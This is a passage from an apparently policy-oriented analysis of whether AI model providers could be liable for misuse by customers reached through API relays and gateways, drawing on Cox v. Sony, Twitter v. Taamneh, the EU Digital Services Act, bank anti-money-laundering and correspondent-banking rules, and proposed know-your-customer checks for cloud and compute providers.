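The 2018 ruling left Cox without a safe harbour in a second, much larger case, in which Sony and other music companies tried to make it pay for its customers' piracy. The facts come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Cox sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. The music companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software detected people sharing pirated songs and recorded the internet address of each connection. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices.

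Cox warned a subscriber after the second notice. It then cut off access until the subscriber replied, later required a phone call, and considered termination after the thirteenth notice. In the period covered by the lawsuit, it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also cited statements by employees who did not want to act on the notices because Cox would lose subscribers' payments. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified.

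A relay could easily keep operating under such a policy. The proxy network that Anthropic described had more than 20,000 accounts, so it could receive 240,000 complaints, spread evenly, before any account received its thirteenth. That is about 1.5 times the number MarkMonitor sent Cox about all of Cox's subscribers.

A Virginia jury found Cox liable for wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, just under $100,000 per work. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, upheld the finding of contributory infringement, which is liability for contributing to someone else's infringement. It reasoned that supplying a service to someone you know will use it to infringe is culpable enough for this liability. The court rejected the jury's other finding, vicarious liability, which applies to those who profit directly from infringement they could supervise, and so ordered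 the damages to be reconsidered.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. The file-sharing company Grokster induced infringement when it promoted its software as a way to copy music. Sony's Betamax video recorder, which the Court considered in 1984, did have a substantial lawful use, because people could record a programme and watch it later.

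Cox had neither encouraged infringement nor offered a service tailored to it. It had discouraged piracy, though weakly, and people use the internet for countless lawful things. Knowing about infringement and failing to act was not enough to make Cox liable, even after 163,148 notices. The music companies objected that this would make section 512 pointless, since no internet provider would need a defence. Thomas answered that section 512 only creates defences, and that Congress had said a company's failure to qualify for them must not count against its other arguments.

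Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the majority's rule. She would have allowed other forms of secondary liability from the common law (judge-made law), including aiding and abetting. She warned that internet providers could now sell connections to known pirates without fear of liability. In one of her examples, a customer tells a shop that a more scrupulous company cut him off for years of piracy. The AI equivalent would be a relay operator who applies to a competitor and discloses that Anthropic banned him.

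Even on her approach, the evidence fell short, because aiding and abetting requires an intention to help the wrong succeed, and Cox knew only which connection people had used, not who had used it. She noted that Cox also sells to smaller regional internet providers that have thousands of customers. She compared these resellers to the middlemen in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, a 2025 case about guns, because Cox neither controlled them nor knew which of their customers were pirates. Her comparison is the closest any justice has come to describing the gateway route, and it favours the company at the top of the chain.

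### Beyond copyright

The Court had reached a similar result about terrorism three years earlier. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that allows claims against those who aid terrorists. The group had used the platforms to recruit and raise money, and the companies' algorithms had recommended its posts. The Court unanimously held that these allegations were not enough, because aiding and abetting requires a defendant to take part consciously and culpably in the wrong to help it succeed. The companies had given the group no special treatment and had only a remote connection with the attack. The justices left open whether a company could be liable if it provides routine services in an unusual way or sells exceptionally dangerous goods.

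Neither decision controls the teacher's claim. *Cox* interprets the Copyright Act, and the majority adopted its narrow rule because Congress had not written secondary liability into that statute. That reason does not apply where a legislature has done so, as California did in AB 621, which covers companies that keep supplying deepfake services after a warning. *Taamneh* may carry more weight outside its own statute, because the justices took their test from the common law of aiding and abetting, which state courts also use. But state judges decide what their own common law requires. Under the California rule that Seeborg applied in *Bouck*, liability depends on whether the defendant knew of the wrong and gave substantial help, so a provider that kept serving a known forger could lose even though a similar defendant would win under *Cox*.

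A trademark suit by the bank might test the reach of *Cox* sooner. Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims, and a forged letter uses the bank's name without permission. Under *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa expects defendants in trademark cases to argue that *Cox* has narrowed that rule.

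In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to sue companies whose tools some customers use to infringe copyright. The decision does not protect a company that infringes directly, and a copyright owner could argue that an AI provider does so when its computers produce the copy.

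### Does a model provider resemble an internet line?

The case for treating OpenAI like Cox is that both sell a general service to the public, most customers use it lawfully, and neither company shares the aims of those who use it unlawfully. But Thomas stressed that internet providers know little about what people do with their connections and can't directly control it. OpenAI receives the full text of each request, computes the answer, and can refuse one request while answering the next, whereas Cox could only cut off the whole household.

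Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between selling a product and running a service. The maker of a video recorder loses contact with it after the sale, but a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can cut one off when it learns how that customer behaves. The criticism is even stronger in the case of a model provider, which does new work for the forger with every request.

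The Fourth Circuit cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee and would have paid the same if they had all stopped infringing. The Supreme Court did not review that ruling. A model provider that charges by the token earns money from each infringing answer, and vicarious liability does not require knowledge of the particular infringement. A music publisher whose lyrics a model reproduces through a gateway would therefore have a better vicarious claim against the provider than Sony had against Cox. The sums may be tiny, though, and the provider would argue that infringement does not attract its customers.

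OpenAI can look more like Cox when a gateway doesn't send safety identifiers, because it then cannot identify the forger, just as Cox could not tell which resident of a student hostel was downloading songs. Under Sotomayor's reasoning, a provider that receives identifiers is therefore easier to sue than one that never asks for them. Courts can't easily correct the incentive not to ask, since they judge what a defendant knew, but a legislature could require resellers to send the identifiers.

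### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to Section 512 than to Section 230, because its protection for hosts depends on what they know. Under Article 6, a company that stores information at a user's request is not liable for that information if it does not know the information is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. In a claim for damages, the host also loses protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they carry or store, but a court may still order a company to stop a particular infringement.

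On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) in Germany held that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, were Google's own content, and refused Google the protection for intermediaries, including hosts. Google had claimed that protection, PPC Land reports. The summaries had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026).

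The judges gave three reasons, which PPC Land (2026) reports from the written judgment. The summaries are worded differently from their sources, they contain claims that appear in none of those sources, and treating them as search results would leave victims of false statements with no legal remedy. The court, a court of first instance, issued a preliminary injunction banning Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. It did not award damages.

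The first two reasons apply to OpenAI's letter as well as to Google's summary. The third is weaker for the letter, because the teacher has a remedy against the forger, at least in theory. Google also presented its summary to the public as an answer, whereas the forger asked for a false letter and sent it himself. A court could therefore deny OpenAI the hosting protection and still find that the false statement was the forger's alone. If generated answers fall outside the Act's protection, OpenAI may also lose the benefit of Article 8 for them, which would leave governments freer to require it to screen what its model writes.

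Article 30 is the nearest thing in platform law to a rule about unknown sellers. It applies to online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders, except those run by small companies. Before a trader can sell, the marketplace must obtain:

- its name, address, telephone number and email address
- a copy of its identity document or an electronic identification
- its payment account details
- its number in a trade register, if it has one
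- its promise to offer only products and services that comply with EU law

The marketplace must make its best efforts to check that the trader's information is reliable and complete, for example against free official databases, but it doesn't have to send inspectors or pay for elaborate investigations. If the trader does not correct false information, the marketplace must suspend the trader. The marketplace must also show buyers who the trader is and keep the records for six months after the relationship ends.

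An app store that sells the letter app to Europeans probably has to do this for the app company. OpenAI does not have to do it for its API customers, because consumers do not buy from them on a marketplace OpenAI runs. A legislature could extend the duty by treating each API customer as a trader. On the wrapper route, the provider would then know which company to contact about a forger, and a victim could find out whom to sue.

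The extended rule would make relays more expensive to run but would not end them. Almost none of the relays that Zhang and colleagues studied were registered companies, so checking company registers would expose operators who posed as firms. Others would sign up as individuals with borrowed or forged papers. If each set of papers cost $20, replacing the papers for all 20,000 accounts in a network would cost $400,000, a heavy expense for a business that sells at a steep discount. Like other customer checks, the rule would do nothing about stolen keys.

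Article 30 requires a European marketplace to verify its traders whether or not it needs the safe harbour, and regulators can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it does not. Under section 512, by contrast, a company adopts a repeat-infringer policy to gain protection from lawsuits, and after *Cox* an internet provider has little reason to do so. The European Act also lets users of a service claim compensation when the company's breach harms them, but the teacher did not use the app store, so she could not claim it.

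The duty also covers only the trader, so the man who uses the letter app would stay unknown. If the trader were a gateway, the marketplace would learn nothing about the businesses that buy access from the gateway. The gateway would not have to check them either, unless it was also a marketplace.

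## How banks must police customers and their customers' customers

American banks, like Europe's online marketplaces, must check their own customers but generally not their customers' customers, and regulators have had decades to observe the effects of that limit. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers, requires banks to help detect money laundering, the disguising of where criminal money came from. American officials have proposed similar customer checks for cloud companies. A bank whose customer is another bank moves money for people it has never met, which puts it in nearly the same position as a model provider that sells to a gateway.

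### One account, from opening to closing

Suppose the letter-app company wants a bank account. Under eCFR's *Subpart B—Programs*, part of the official online text of federal regulations, the bank must obtain the company's name, address and taxpayer number before it opens the account. It must then verify the company's identity within a reasonable time, perhaps from its articles of incorporation, and compare the name with government lists of terrorists. It has to reach a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, and its written procedures must cover when to refuse the account, close it or report the matter if it can't. It must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

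The bank must also learn who owns and runs the company. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) define the "beneficial owners" as every individual who owns 25 per cent or more, directly or through other companies, plus one person who runs the business. In FinCEN's example, a woman who owns 20 per cent of a customer through one company and 16⅔ per cent through another counts as a beneficial owner because her stakes total 36⅔ per cent. But if five people each own a fifth of the letter-app company, none reaches the threshold, and the bank need only record whoever manages it.

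In this check, the bank must verify that the people named as owners exist, but it may accept the customer's account of who owns what unless it knows something that casts doubt on it. A relay operator could probably pass by naming a cooperative cousin as the owner and supplying a copy of the cousin's passport. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that banks had hoped to compare such answers with a federal ownership register, but in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting to it. Since February, banks have also been allowed to skip the ownership check when an existing customer opens another account, unless they have reason to doubt the earlier answers or their own risk procedures call for a new check.

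Next the bank develops a risk profile based on what the customer does and the expected account activity. The letter-app company might expect thousands of card payments of $9 each. Software then compares the real activity with the profile and raises an alert when they don't match, for instance if the account receives $80,000 in cash and wires it abroad the next day. Cash transactions above $10,000 in a day trigger a separate report, even if nobody suspects anything.

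An employee examines the alert and decides whether to send FinCEN a suspicious activity report. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires one when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that someone is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation. The bank must file within 30 days of detecting the facts, or within 60 days if it has not identified a suspect. If the laundering is ongoing, it must also telephone the police immediately.

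"Reason to suspect" is a lower standard than the actual knowledge that aiding and abetting usually requires, and a bank cannot avoid the duty to report by leaving its alerts unread. Congress could impose such a demanding duty because it also protected banks that report. The customer cannot sue over the report, although appeals courts have disagreed about whether this protection requires the bank to have acted in good faith. The bank may not tell the customer that a report exists, and it must refuse to produce one even under subpoena.

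Secrecy rules have made many banks reluctant to tell customers anything. In September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), regulators reminded banks that only a suspicious activity report and its existence are secret. A bank may still ask a customer where money came from, or explain that it froze an account because of suspected fraud. The same rule would suit a model provider, which would want to ask a gateway about a suspicious customer without disclosing that it had told the police.

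A bank that files a report can decide whether to close the account, and the police sometimes ask it to keep the account open so that they can watch it. That option has no good equivalent in the letter-app case, because the forger would get more letters every day that OpenAI left his account open for investigators.

The forger also needs a bank account. If the retired teacher wired him $30,000 and he moved it abroad the same afternoon, his bank would probably have to report him, and the report would include a name and address that OpenAI never had.

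### When the customer is another bank

A foreign bank that wants to make payments in dollars usually opens a correspondent account at an American bank. The American bank knows the foreign bank but sees its customers only as names on payment instructions, if at all. The foreign bank may let smaller banks use the account. Regulators call this "nested" or "downstream" banking, and the customers at the end of the chain may be three or four institutions away from the American bank.

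Section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, requires American banks to have a due diligence programme for the correspondent accounts they hold for foreign banks. FFIEC's *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions*, part of a manual that federal bank examiners share, lists what the American bank must weigh, including the foreign bank's business and markets, the account's purpose and expected activity, the quality of supervision in the foreign bank's home country, and the foreign bank's record on money laundering. The American bank must also review the account periodically to see whether the activity matches what it expected, but it does not ordinarily have to examine every payment.

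American banks must look more closely at foreign banks with offshore licences, which bar a bank from dealing with residents of the licensing country, and at those licensed by countries formally identified as uncooperative or as money-laundering concerns. The American bank must take reasonable steps to find out whether other foreign banks use such a bank's account and, where appropriate, which ones. If the foreign bank isn't publicly traded, the American bank must identify everyone who owns 10 per cent or more of any class of its shares. If the foreign bank's customers can operate the account themselves, an arrangement known as a payable-through account, the American bank must, as appropriate, learn who can direct payments and whose money it is.

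A payable-through account is the closest banking equivalent to a gateway. An ordinary correspondent bank takes its customer's instruction and makes the payment itself, much as a wrapper takes a user's description and writes the request. The holder of a payable-through account gives its customers nearly direct access, so the law requires more information about those customers. OpenAI's approval rule similarly distinguishes gateways from ordinary apps.

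| Rule | Which foreign banks it covers | What the American bank must learn about those behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Section 312, general programme | Any with a correspondent account | Enough about markets and types of customer to judge the risk |
| Section 312, enhanced checks | Those with offshore licences or licences from listed countries | Whether other banks use the account and, as appropriate, which |
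| Section 313 | Shell banks | Whether a shell bank is using another bank's account |
| Section 311 | Any that the Treasury singles out | Depends on the order, which can require the bank to identify the account's users or ban the account |

Section 313 bars American banks from holding accounts for shell banks, which are foreign banks with no physical presence anywhere. To have a presence, a bank needs a fixed address (a website is not enough), at least one full-time employee, records kept there and a supervisor who can inspect them. Banks that belong to a properly supervised banking group are exempt. The American bank must also take reasonable steps to stop a shell bank from using another foreign bank's account. FinCEN's rule, *Anti-Money Laundering Requirements* (2002), lets it do this mainly by getting a certificate from the foreign bank, renewed every three years. In it, the foreign bank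 confirms that it isn't a shell and doesn't pass the account's services on to one, and names its owners and an agent in the United States who can receive legal papers. If the foreign bank ignores an American subpoena, the Treasury or the Attorney General can order the American bank to close the account within ten business days.

A similar rule for AI would be cheap to run. A gateway would certify that it doesn't resell to anonymous businesses, and would name someone a victim could serve with a lawsuit. Most of the relays that Zhang and colleagues found would count as shells. The certificate depends on an honest intermediary, though. It would keep relays from buying through approved gateways, but would do little about a relay that poses as an ordinary customer.

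Section 311 lets the Treasury act against a bank or country that it finds to be of "primary money laundering concern". BankersOnline's *Difference between Sections 311 & 312 of USAPA* explains that the measures range from identifying the customers who use a correspondent account to forbidding the account. In February 2018 FinCEN proposed cutting off ABLV, then one of Latvia's largest banks. Depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks, before FinCEN had made the rule final, the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail. A blacklist of relays would have much less effect, because a relay has no reputation to protect and can reopen under another name.

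### Must a bank know its customer's customers?

Many bankers came to believe that they had to know the customers of the foreign banks they served. The U.S. Treasury and Federal Banking Agencies' *Joint Fact Sheet on Foreign Correspondent Banking* (August 2016), issued to correct this belief, states that there is "no general requirement" to conduct due diligence on a foreign bank's customers. The Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profits that had trouble sending money abroad, welcomed the statement as the end of a myth. The examiners' manual now repeats it almost word for word.

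Under the same documents, an American bank should still consider how much it needs to know about a foreign bank's customers to judge the risk, report suspicious activity and obey sanctions. It may also need to ask about the people behind particular payments. Suppose a foreign bank has explained that it serves coffee exporters in one country and expects to move $5 million a month. If $40 million a month starts arriving from a country where it has no known business, both the place and the volume are signs of nesting under the examiners' manual. The American bank should then find out who is sending the money. It has no general duty to investigate the foreign bank's customers, but it does have a duty to inquire when activity in the account no longer matches the business described.

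Regulators can accept this because the foreign bank normally has its own supervisor and its own duty to check its customers. They expect more of a bank when the middleman has no such duty. American payment processors, which collect money for shops and telemarketers through their own bank accounts, are mostly outside the anti-money-laundering rules. Examiners therefore expect a bank to look into the processor's merchants as well as the processor, and to watch how many payments customers reject.

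The bank needs to break that figure down by merchant. Say a processor sends 100,000 debits a month through its bank, and one crooked merchant accounts for 2,000 of them, of which 400 come back as unauthorised. The merchant's rate is 20 per cent, but the processor's overall rate is only 0.4 per cent. That is just under the 0.5 per cent at which Nacha, the body that writes the rules for automatic debits, starts making inquiries. OpenAI has the same problem with the forger in the letter app, because the app's other users lower its overall rate of misuse.

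Four Oaks, a small bank in North Carolina, paid $1.2 million in 2014 to settle Justice Department claims that it had failed to police a customer's customers. The department alleged that the bank had let a Texas payment processor make about $2.4 billion in debits, many for fraudulent merchants, despite plain warnings, and had earned more than $850,000 in fees.

Many financial apps offer accounts that a partner bank holds, sometimes by pooling thousands of users' money in one account. Whether each user is the bank's own customer depends on the arrangement. In 2016 guidance on prepaid cards, regulators said that a cardholder who can reload the card or borrow on it is the bank's customer, and that the company running the card scheme is the bank's agent. The bank may then leave checks on cardholders to that company but is responsible for any mistakes.

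A bank can shift more responsibility only under a narrow exception in the identification rule. It may rely on another institution's checks if doing so is reasonable, if that institution has a federal regulator and its own anti-money-laundering programme, and if that institution certifies every year that it is doing the checks. Most apps and every AI gateway would fail the second condition, since no federal regulator supervises them for this purpose.

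The bankruptcy of Synapse, a company that connected apps to partner banks, showed the risks of trusting an unsupervised middleman. When it filed in April 2024, more than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million. Synapse's records of who owned the money did not match the banks' holdings, so the banks had no reliable list of owners. The trustee estimated the shortfall at between $65 million and $96 million. A model provider that expects its gateways to keep records of their users has reason to test those records before it needs them.

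### Fines, prosecutions and the victims

According to the 2016 fact sheet, banks correct about 95 per cent of the deficiencies that examiners find, and face no enforcement action for them. Regulators can order a bank to change its practices and, in more serious cases, fine it. Prosecutors typically bring charges only when they have enough evidence of wilful wrongdoing.

In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Bank Secrecy Act and to launder money, and agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and regulators. Its executives had held the compliance budget flat while the bank grew. Between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank processed some $18.3 trillion of transactions without automated monitoring. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one of them gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000. Regulators also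 capped the size of its American retail bank, which may matter more to shareholders than the fine.

Later penalties have been smaller. FinCEN fined the brokerage arm of UBS $125 million in August 2026 for wilful violations. It was FinCEN's second action against the firm and its largest ever against a broker. New York's regulator fined Swedbank $50 million in July for withholding information from investigators, not for the laundering itself.

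Victims have no automatic right to any of this money. Federal courts have consistently held that the Bank Secrecy Act does not let private people sue, so the teacher could not sue the forger's bank for failing to report him. Banks also generally have no duty to protect strangers from their dishonest customers.

Victims have got further by showing that a bank knew about the fraud and helped. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court rejected a claim that banks had aided men who looted a company, even though the men had allegedly carried cash out in unmarked duffel bags. The judges held that the banks had to know of the particular wrong, not just suspect some sort of crime. By contrast, investors defrauded by the Florida lawyer Scott Rothstein had evidence that a regional vice-president at TD Bank had helped to reassure them that their money was locked in its accounts. In 2012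 a jury awarded one group of them $67 million, and an appeals court upheld the verdict two years later.

A federal statute can also give victims a claim they would otherwise lack. JPMorgan Chase agreed in 2023 to pay $290 million to women whom its former client Jeffrey Epstein had abused, after a judge allowed them to argue that it had knowingly benefited from a sex-trafficking venture. The Tennessee plaintiffs are suing xAI under the same law. JPMorgan did not admit liability. It had also dealt directly with Epstein for years, whereas nobody alleges that xAI dealt with the perpetrator in the Tennessee case.

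All these cases are harder to prove because victims can't obtain a bank's suspicious activity reports, which would often be the best evidence of what the bank knew. They can obtain the underlying account records. If Congress copied this rule for AI, the teacher could still obtain the provider's own flags on the forty bank letters, but not any report it sent the police about them.

A legislature could change both the secrecy and the lack of a private claim. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sender's and recipient's firms split the cost, and the victim doesn't have to show that either was careless.

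### What the reports cost and what they catch

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. By pooling them, it can see things that no single bank could. Morrison Foerster notes that FinCEN searched its files for crypto investment scams run from overseas and found 33,904 reports, filed between September 2023 and December 2025 and covering about $12.7 billion. That total is what banks reported, often after the money had gone, and it does not measure how much anyone recovered.

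The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report. It estimated that more than 72 per cent had used reports filed under the Act in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The survey shows that the reports are useful to many of these staff, but gives little indication of what share of the reports is useful.

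The usual source on how often law enforcement follows up on banks' reports is a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks. In 2017, the 19 banks it surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts, filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports and spent $2.4 billion. At the median bank, about 4 per cent of the reports led to a follow-up. Very roughly, 10,000 alerts produced 400 reports and 16 inquiries. The study's sponsors want lighter rules, and the 4 per cent figure leaves out investigators who read a report without contacting the bank. But even if the true figure were five times as high, four in five reports would have had no visible result.

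Complying with the Act costs small banks proportionally more than large ones. The GAO examined 11 banks of different sizes and found that compliance had cost them between about $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018. That was about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and under 1 per cent at each of the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to give a national average, but one would expect this difference because much of the expense is fixed. For the same reason, compliance would take a larger share of a small AI gateway's spending than of a large one's.

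Whether these rules stop much crime is disputed. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze well under 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system, probably around 0.2 per cent. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol calculated that the rules affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances, and that complying with them costs banks and taxpayers more than a hundred times what governments recover.

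Both estimates divide one uncertain number by another, because countries record seizures badly and nobody knows how much criminal money there is. Levi, Reuter and Halliday had already argued, in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018), that the available figures cannot show whether the system works. Seizures are also a poor measure of prevention, since a launderer who gives up, or who pays more for a slower method, leaves nothing to seize. The critics have shown that the system recovers very little money, but neither they nor its defenders have shown whether it deters much crime.

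### Crying wolf

Part of the waste may come from the penalties themselves. The economist Előd Takáts makes this argument in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank monitors transactions and forms a judgment about each one, but can't fully convey that judgment to the government. The bank chooses which transactions to report, and pays a fine if it fails to report one that turns out to be laundering. The government has limited staff and uses the reports to choose whom to investigate.

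Suppose a report costs a bank $50 to file and the fine for missing a launderer is $10,000. Reporting a customer saves the bank money on average if the chance that the customer is a launderer and the government later finds out is more than one in 200 ($50 ÷ $10,000). With a $1 million fine, the threshold drops to one in 20,000, so the bank reports almost anyone.

The government then loses the benefit of the bank's judgment. If the bank reports only its 100 most suspicious customers and 30 are criminals, investigators who can handle 100 cases find all 30. If it reports 2,000 customers, including 60 criminals, and investigators can't tell the strong reports from the weak ones, they will find only about three in their 100 cases. Takáts found the American record consistent with the model, and suggested lower fines or a fee for each report. With the $1 million fine, a $5,000 fee would bring the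 reporting threshold back to about one in 200.

The model assumes that investigators can't sort the reports themselves. FinCEN's search for crypto scams suggests that this is now only partly true, because software can find connections among reports that mean nothing on their own. The warning still applies to AI providers, because a provider facing heavy fines for missing forgers would have a strong incentive to report every letter written in a bank's name, legitimate or not.

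### Closing the accounts of whole groups

A bank can also avoid the risk by refusing customers. Suppose an American bank earns $20,000 a year from a small foreign bank's correspondent account, which costs $30,000 a year to monitor properly. The American bank has no reason to find out whether the foreign bank is honest, since the account loses money either way.

The number of correspondent relationships worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose, according to Rice, von Peter and Boar in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020). Using records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment messages, they found steeper falls in countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. That pattern fits banks responding sensibly to risk, but it also means that honest people in those countries lost access along with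 criminals, and the data cannot distinguish between the two groups.

Regulation Tomorrow's *United States bank regulators discuss their expectations* (2016) describes concern that American banks were dropping foreign banks as customers to escape scrutiny. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, responded that it does not direct them to close whole categories of account, according to Mondaq's *An Update on Foreign Correspondent Banking*. The denial was probably accurate, but banks would still have had a reason to close those accounts if doing so was the cheapest way to satisfy an examiner.

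Banks have also closed or restricted accounts inside the United States. A 2018 GAO report on banks near the Mexican border, based on a survey and account data, found that most of the banks had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. An estimated 80 per cent had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk because such customers attract heavier oversight. A survey of American charities working abroad, commissioned by the Charity & Security Network and published in 2017, found that two-thirds had had trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were much more common than account closures, which about 6 per cent reported. Some charities carried cash instead, which is harder to trace.

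If providers had to answer for their gateways' customers, they could make the same calculation as banks. They would keep serving a large cloud marketplace but drop a new gateway with $300 a month in revenue because it would not be worth reviewing. Some of that gateway's honest customers would then buy from relays, as some honest customers did when Anthropic closed its service to their regions.

### FinCEN's reform of 2026

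FinCEN has accepted much of this criticism. In April 2026 it withdrew a 2024 proposal that banks had criticised as another layer of paperwork, and proposed what its *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) calls a fundamental reform. In its summary of the changes, FinCEN (2026) concedes that the existing rules set no standard for whether a bank's programme is effective. Under the proposed rules, banks would direct more effort towards their riskiest customers and could devote less to the rest. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* adds that a programme could count as effective without catching every misuse.

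Under the proposal, a bank that had properly established its programme would face enforcement or significant supervisory action over it only for a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*. Other federal regulators would have to notify and consult FinCEN before taking major action. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the April proposal, published a matching one in July. Banks would have 12 months to adapt after FinCEN issued a final rule.

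On 17 November, FinCEN separately proposed making permanent February's relief from repeated checks on who owns a customer (FDIC, 2026). Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026) reports that the rule would also expressly allow banks to ask for extra information about owners and specify what they must collect about each one. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) indicates that the proposal would touch on immigration status, which has little to do with whether a company launders money.

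By Takáts's reasoning, the April proposal should reduce defensive reporting, because a bank would no longer expect punishment for an isolated miss. It could also make banks careless, because only large failures would count. TD Bank's failure to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions would be "systemic" under any reading, but a failure to monitor one processor or one nested bank might not be.

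## Customer checks for cloud and AI companies

Congress requires American banks to check their customers, but no general American law requires the same of companies that rent out computers or sell access to AI models. Officials have been trying to create such a duty since January 2021, when Donald Trump, on the last full day of his first term, ordered the Commerce Department to write rules that would make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Hackers had been renting American servers, attacking American targets from them and moving to other servers before investigators caught up. Some could rent through foreign resellers that might not record their customers' names, leaving investigators with no one who could identify the hackers.

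### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

Commerce published its draft three years later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The law firm Steptoe's summary, *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, compares the main requirement to banks' customer identification programmes. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a cloud company would have to obtain a name, an address, an email address, a telephone number, payment details and the network addresses from which the customer used the service. It would also need the names of everyone who controlled a corporate customer or owned at least 25 per cent of it. It would have to verify these details well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was, the standard that banks must meet.

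American customers would not have to prove their identity, but the cloud company would have to take reasonable care to establish that customers who claimed to be American were. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. Companies commenting on an earlier outline had reported that cloud providers normally asked only for an email address and a means of payment. Some commenters doubted that any check would stop a skilled hacker.

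An American reseller would count as a cloud provider and need its own programme, though it could adopt its supplier's by agreement. Commerce cannot easily regulate a reseller in Hanoi, so it proposed to make the American supplier do it. The supplier would have to:

- ensure that each foreign reseller ran a written identification programme that met the American standard
- give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request, and certify every reseller's programme once a year
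- take steps to close a reseller's account on evidence that the reseller was neglecting the programme or making no good-faith effort to prevent hacking
- end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing would otherwise increase the risk of misuse

These duties are stricter than the ones American banks have towards foreign banks, which normally have their own supervisors. Nobody supervises cloud resellers in this way, so the supplier would have to do it. The draft defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and Commerce could infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts.

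OpenAI's API would probably have fallen outside the proposal, which covered services on which customers can run software of their choice, because API customers only send requests to a model that the provider runs. A foreigner who rented an American server to run a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion would have had to give the server company a name, and so would a foreign relay operator who rented one to forward requests. But the model provider would not have learned the relay operator's name. A separate part of the proposal would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, but not people who only used such models.

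Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI, which contained the instructions about foreign resellers, but not the 2021 order on identity checks. In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, called restrictions on cloud access to advanced AI chips "non-existent". The committee was describing chip access, not identity checks, but its description is consistent with the proposal having stalled.

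### Checks on the biggest buyers of computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a narrower scheme that would check only customers who buy enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. The cloud company would verify the customer's business, directors and owners, ask what the computing power was for, look into anyone the customer sublet it to, and report high-risk cases to the government. It would not have to read the customer's code or data, because it could calculate total use from the hours it already bills for each chip.

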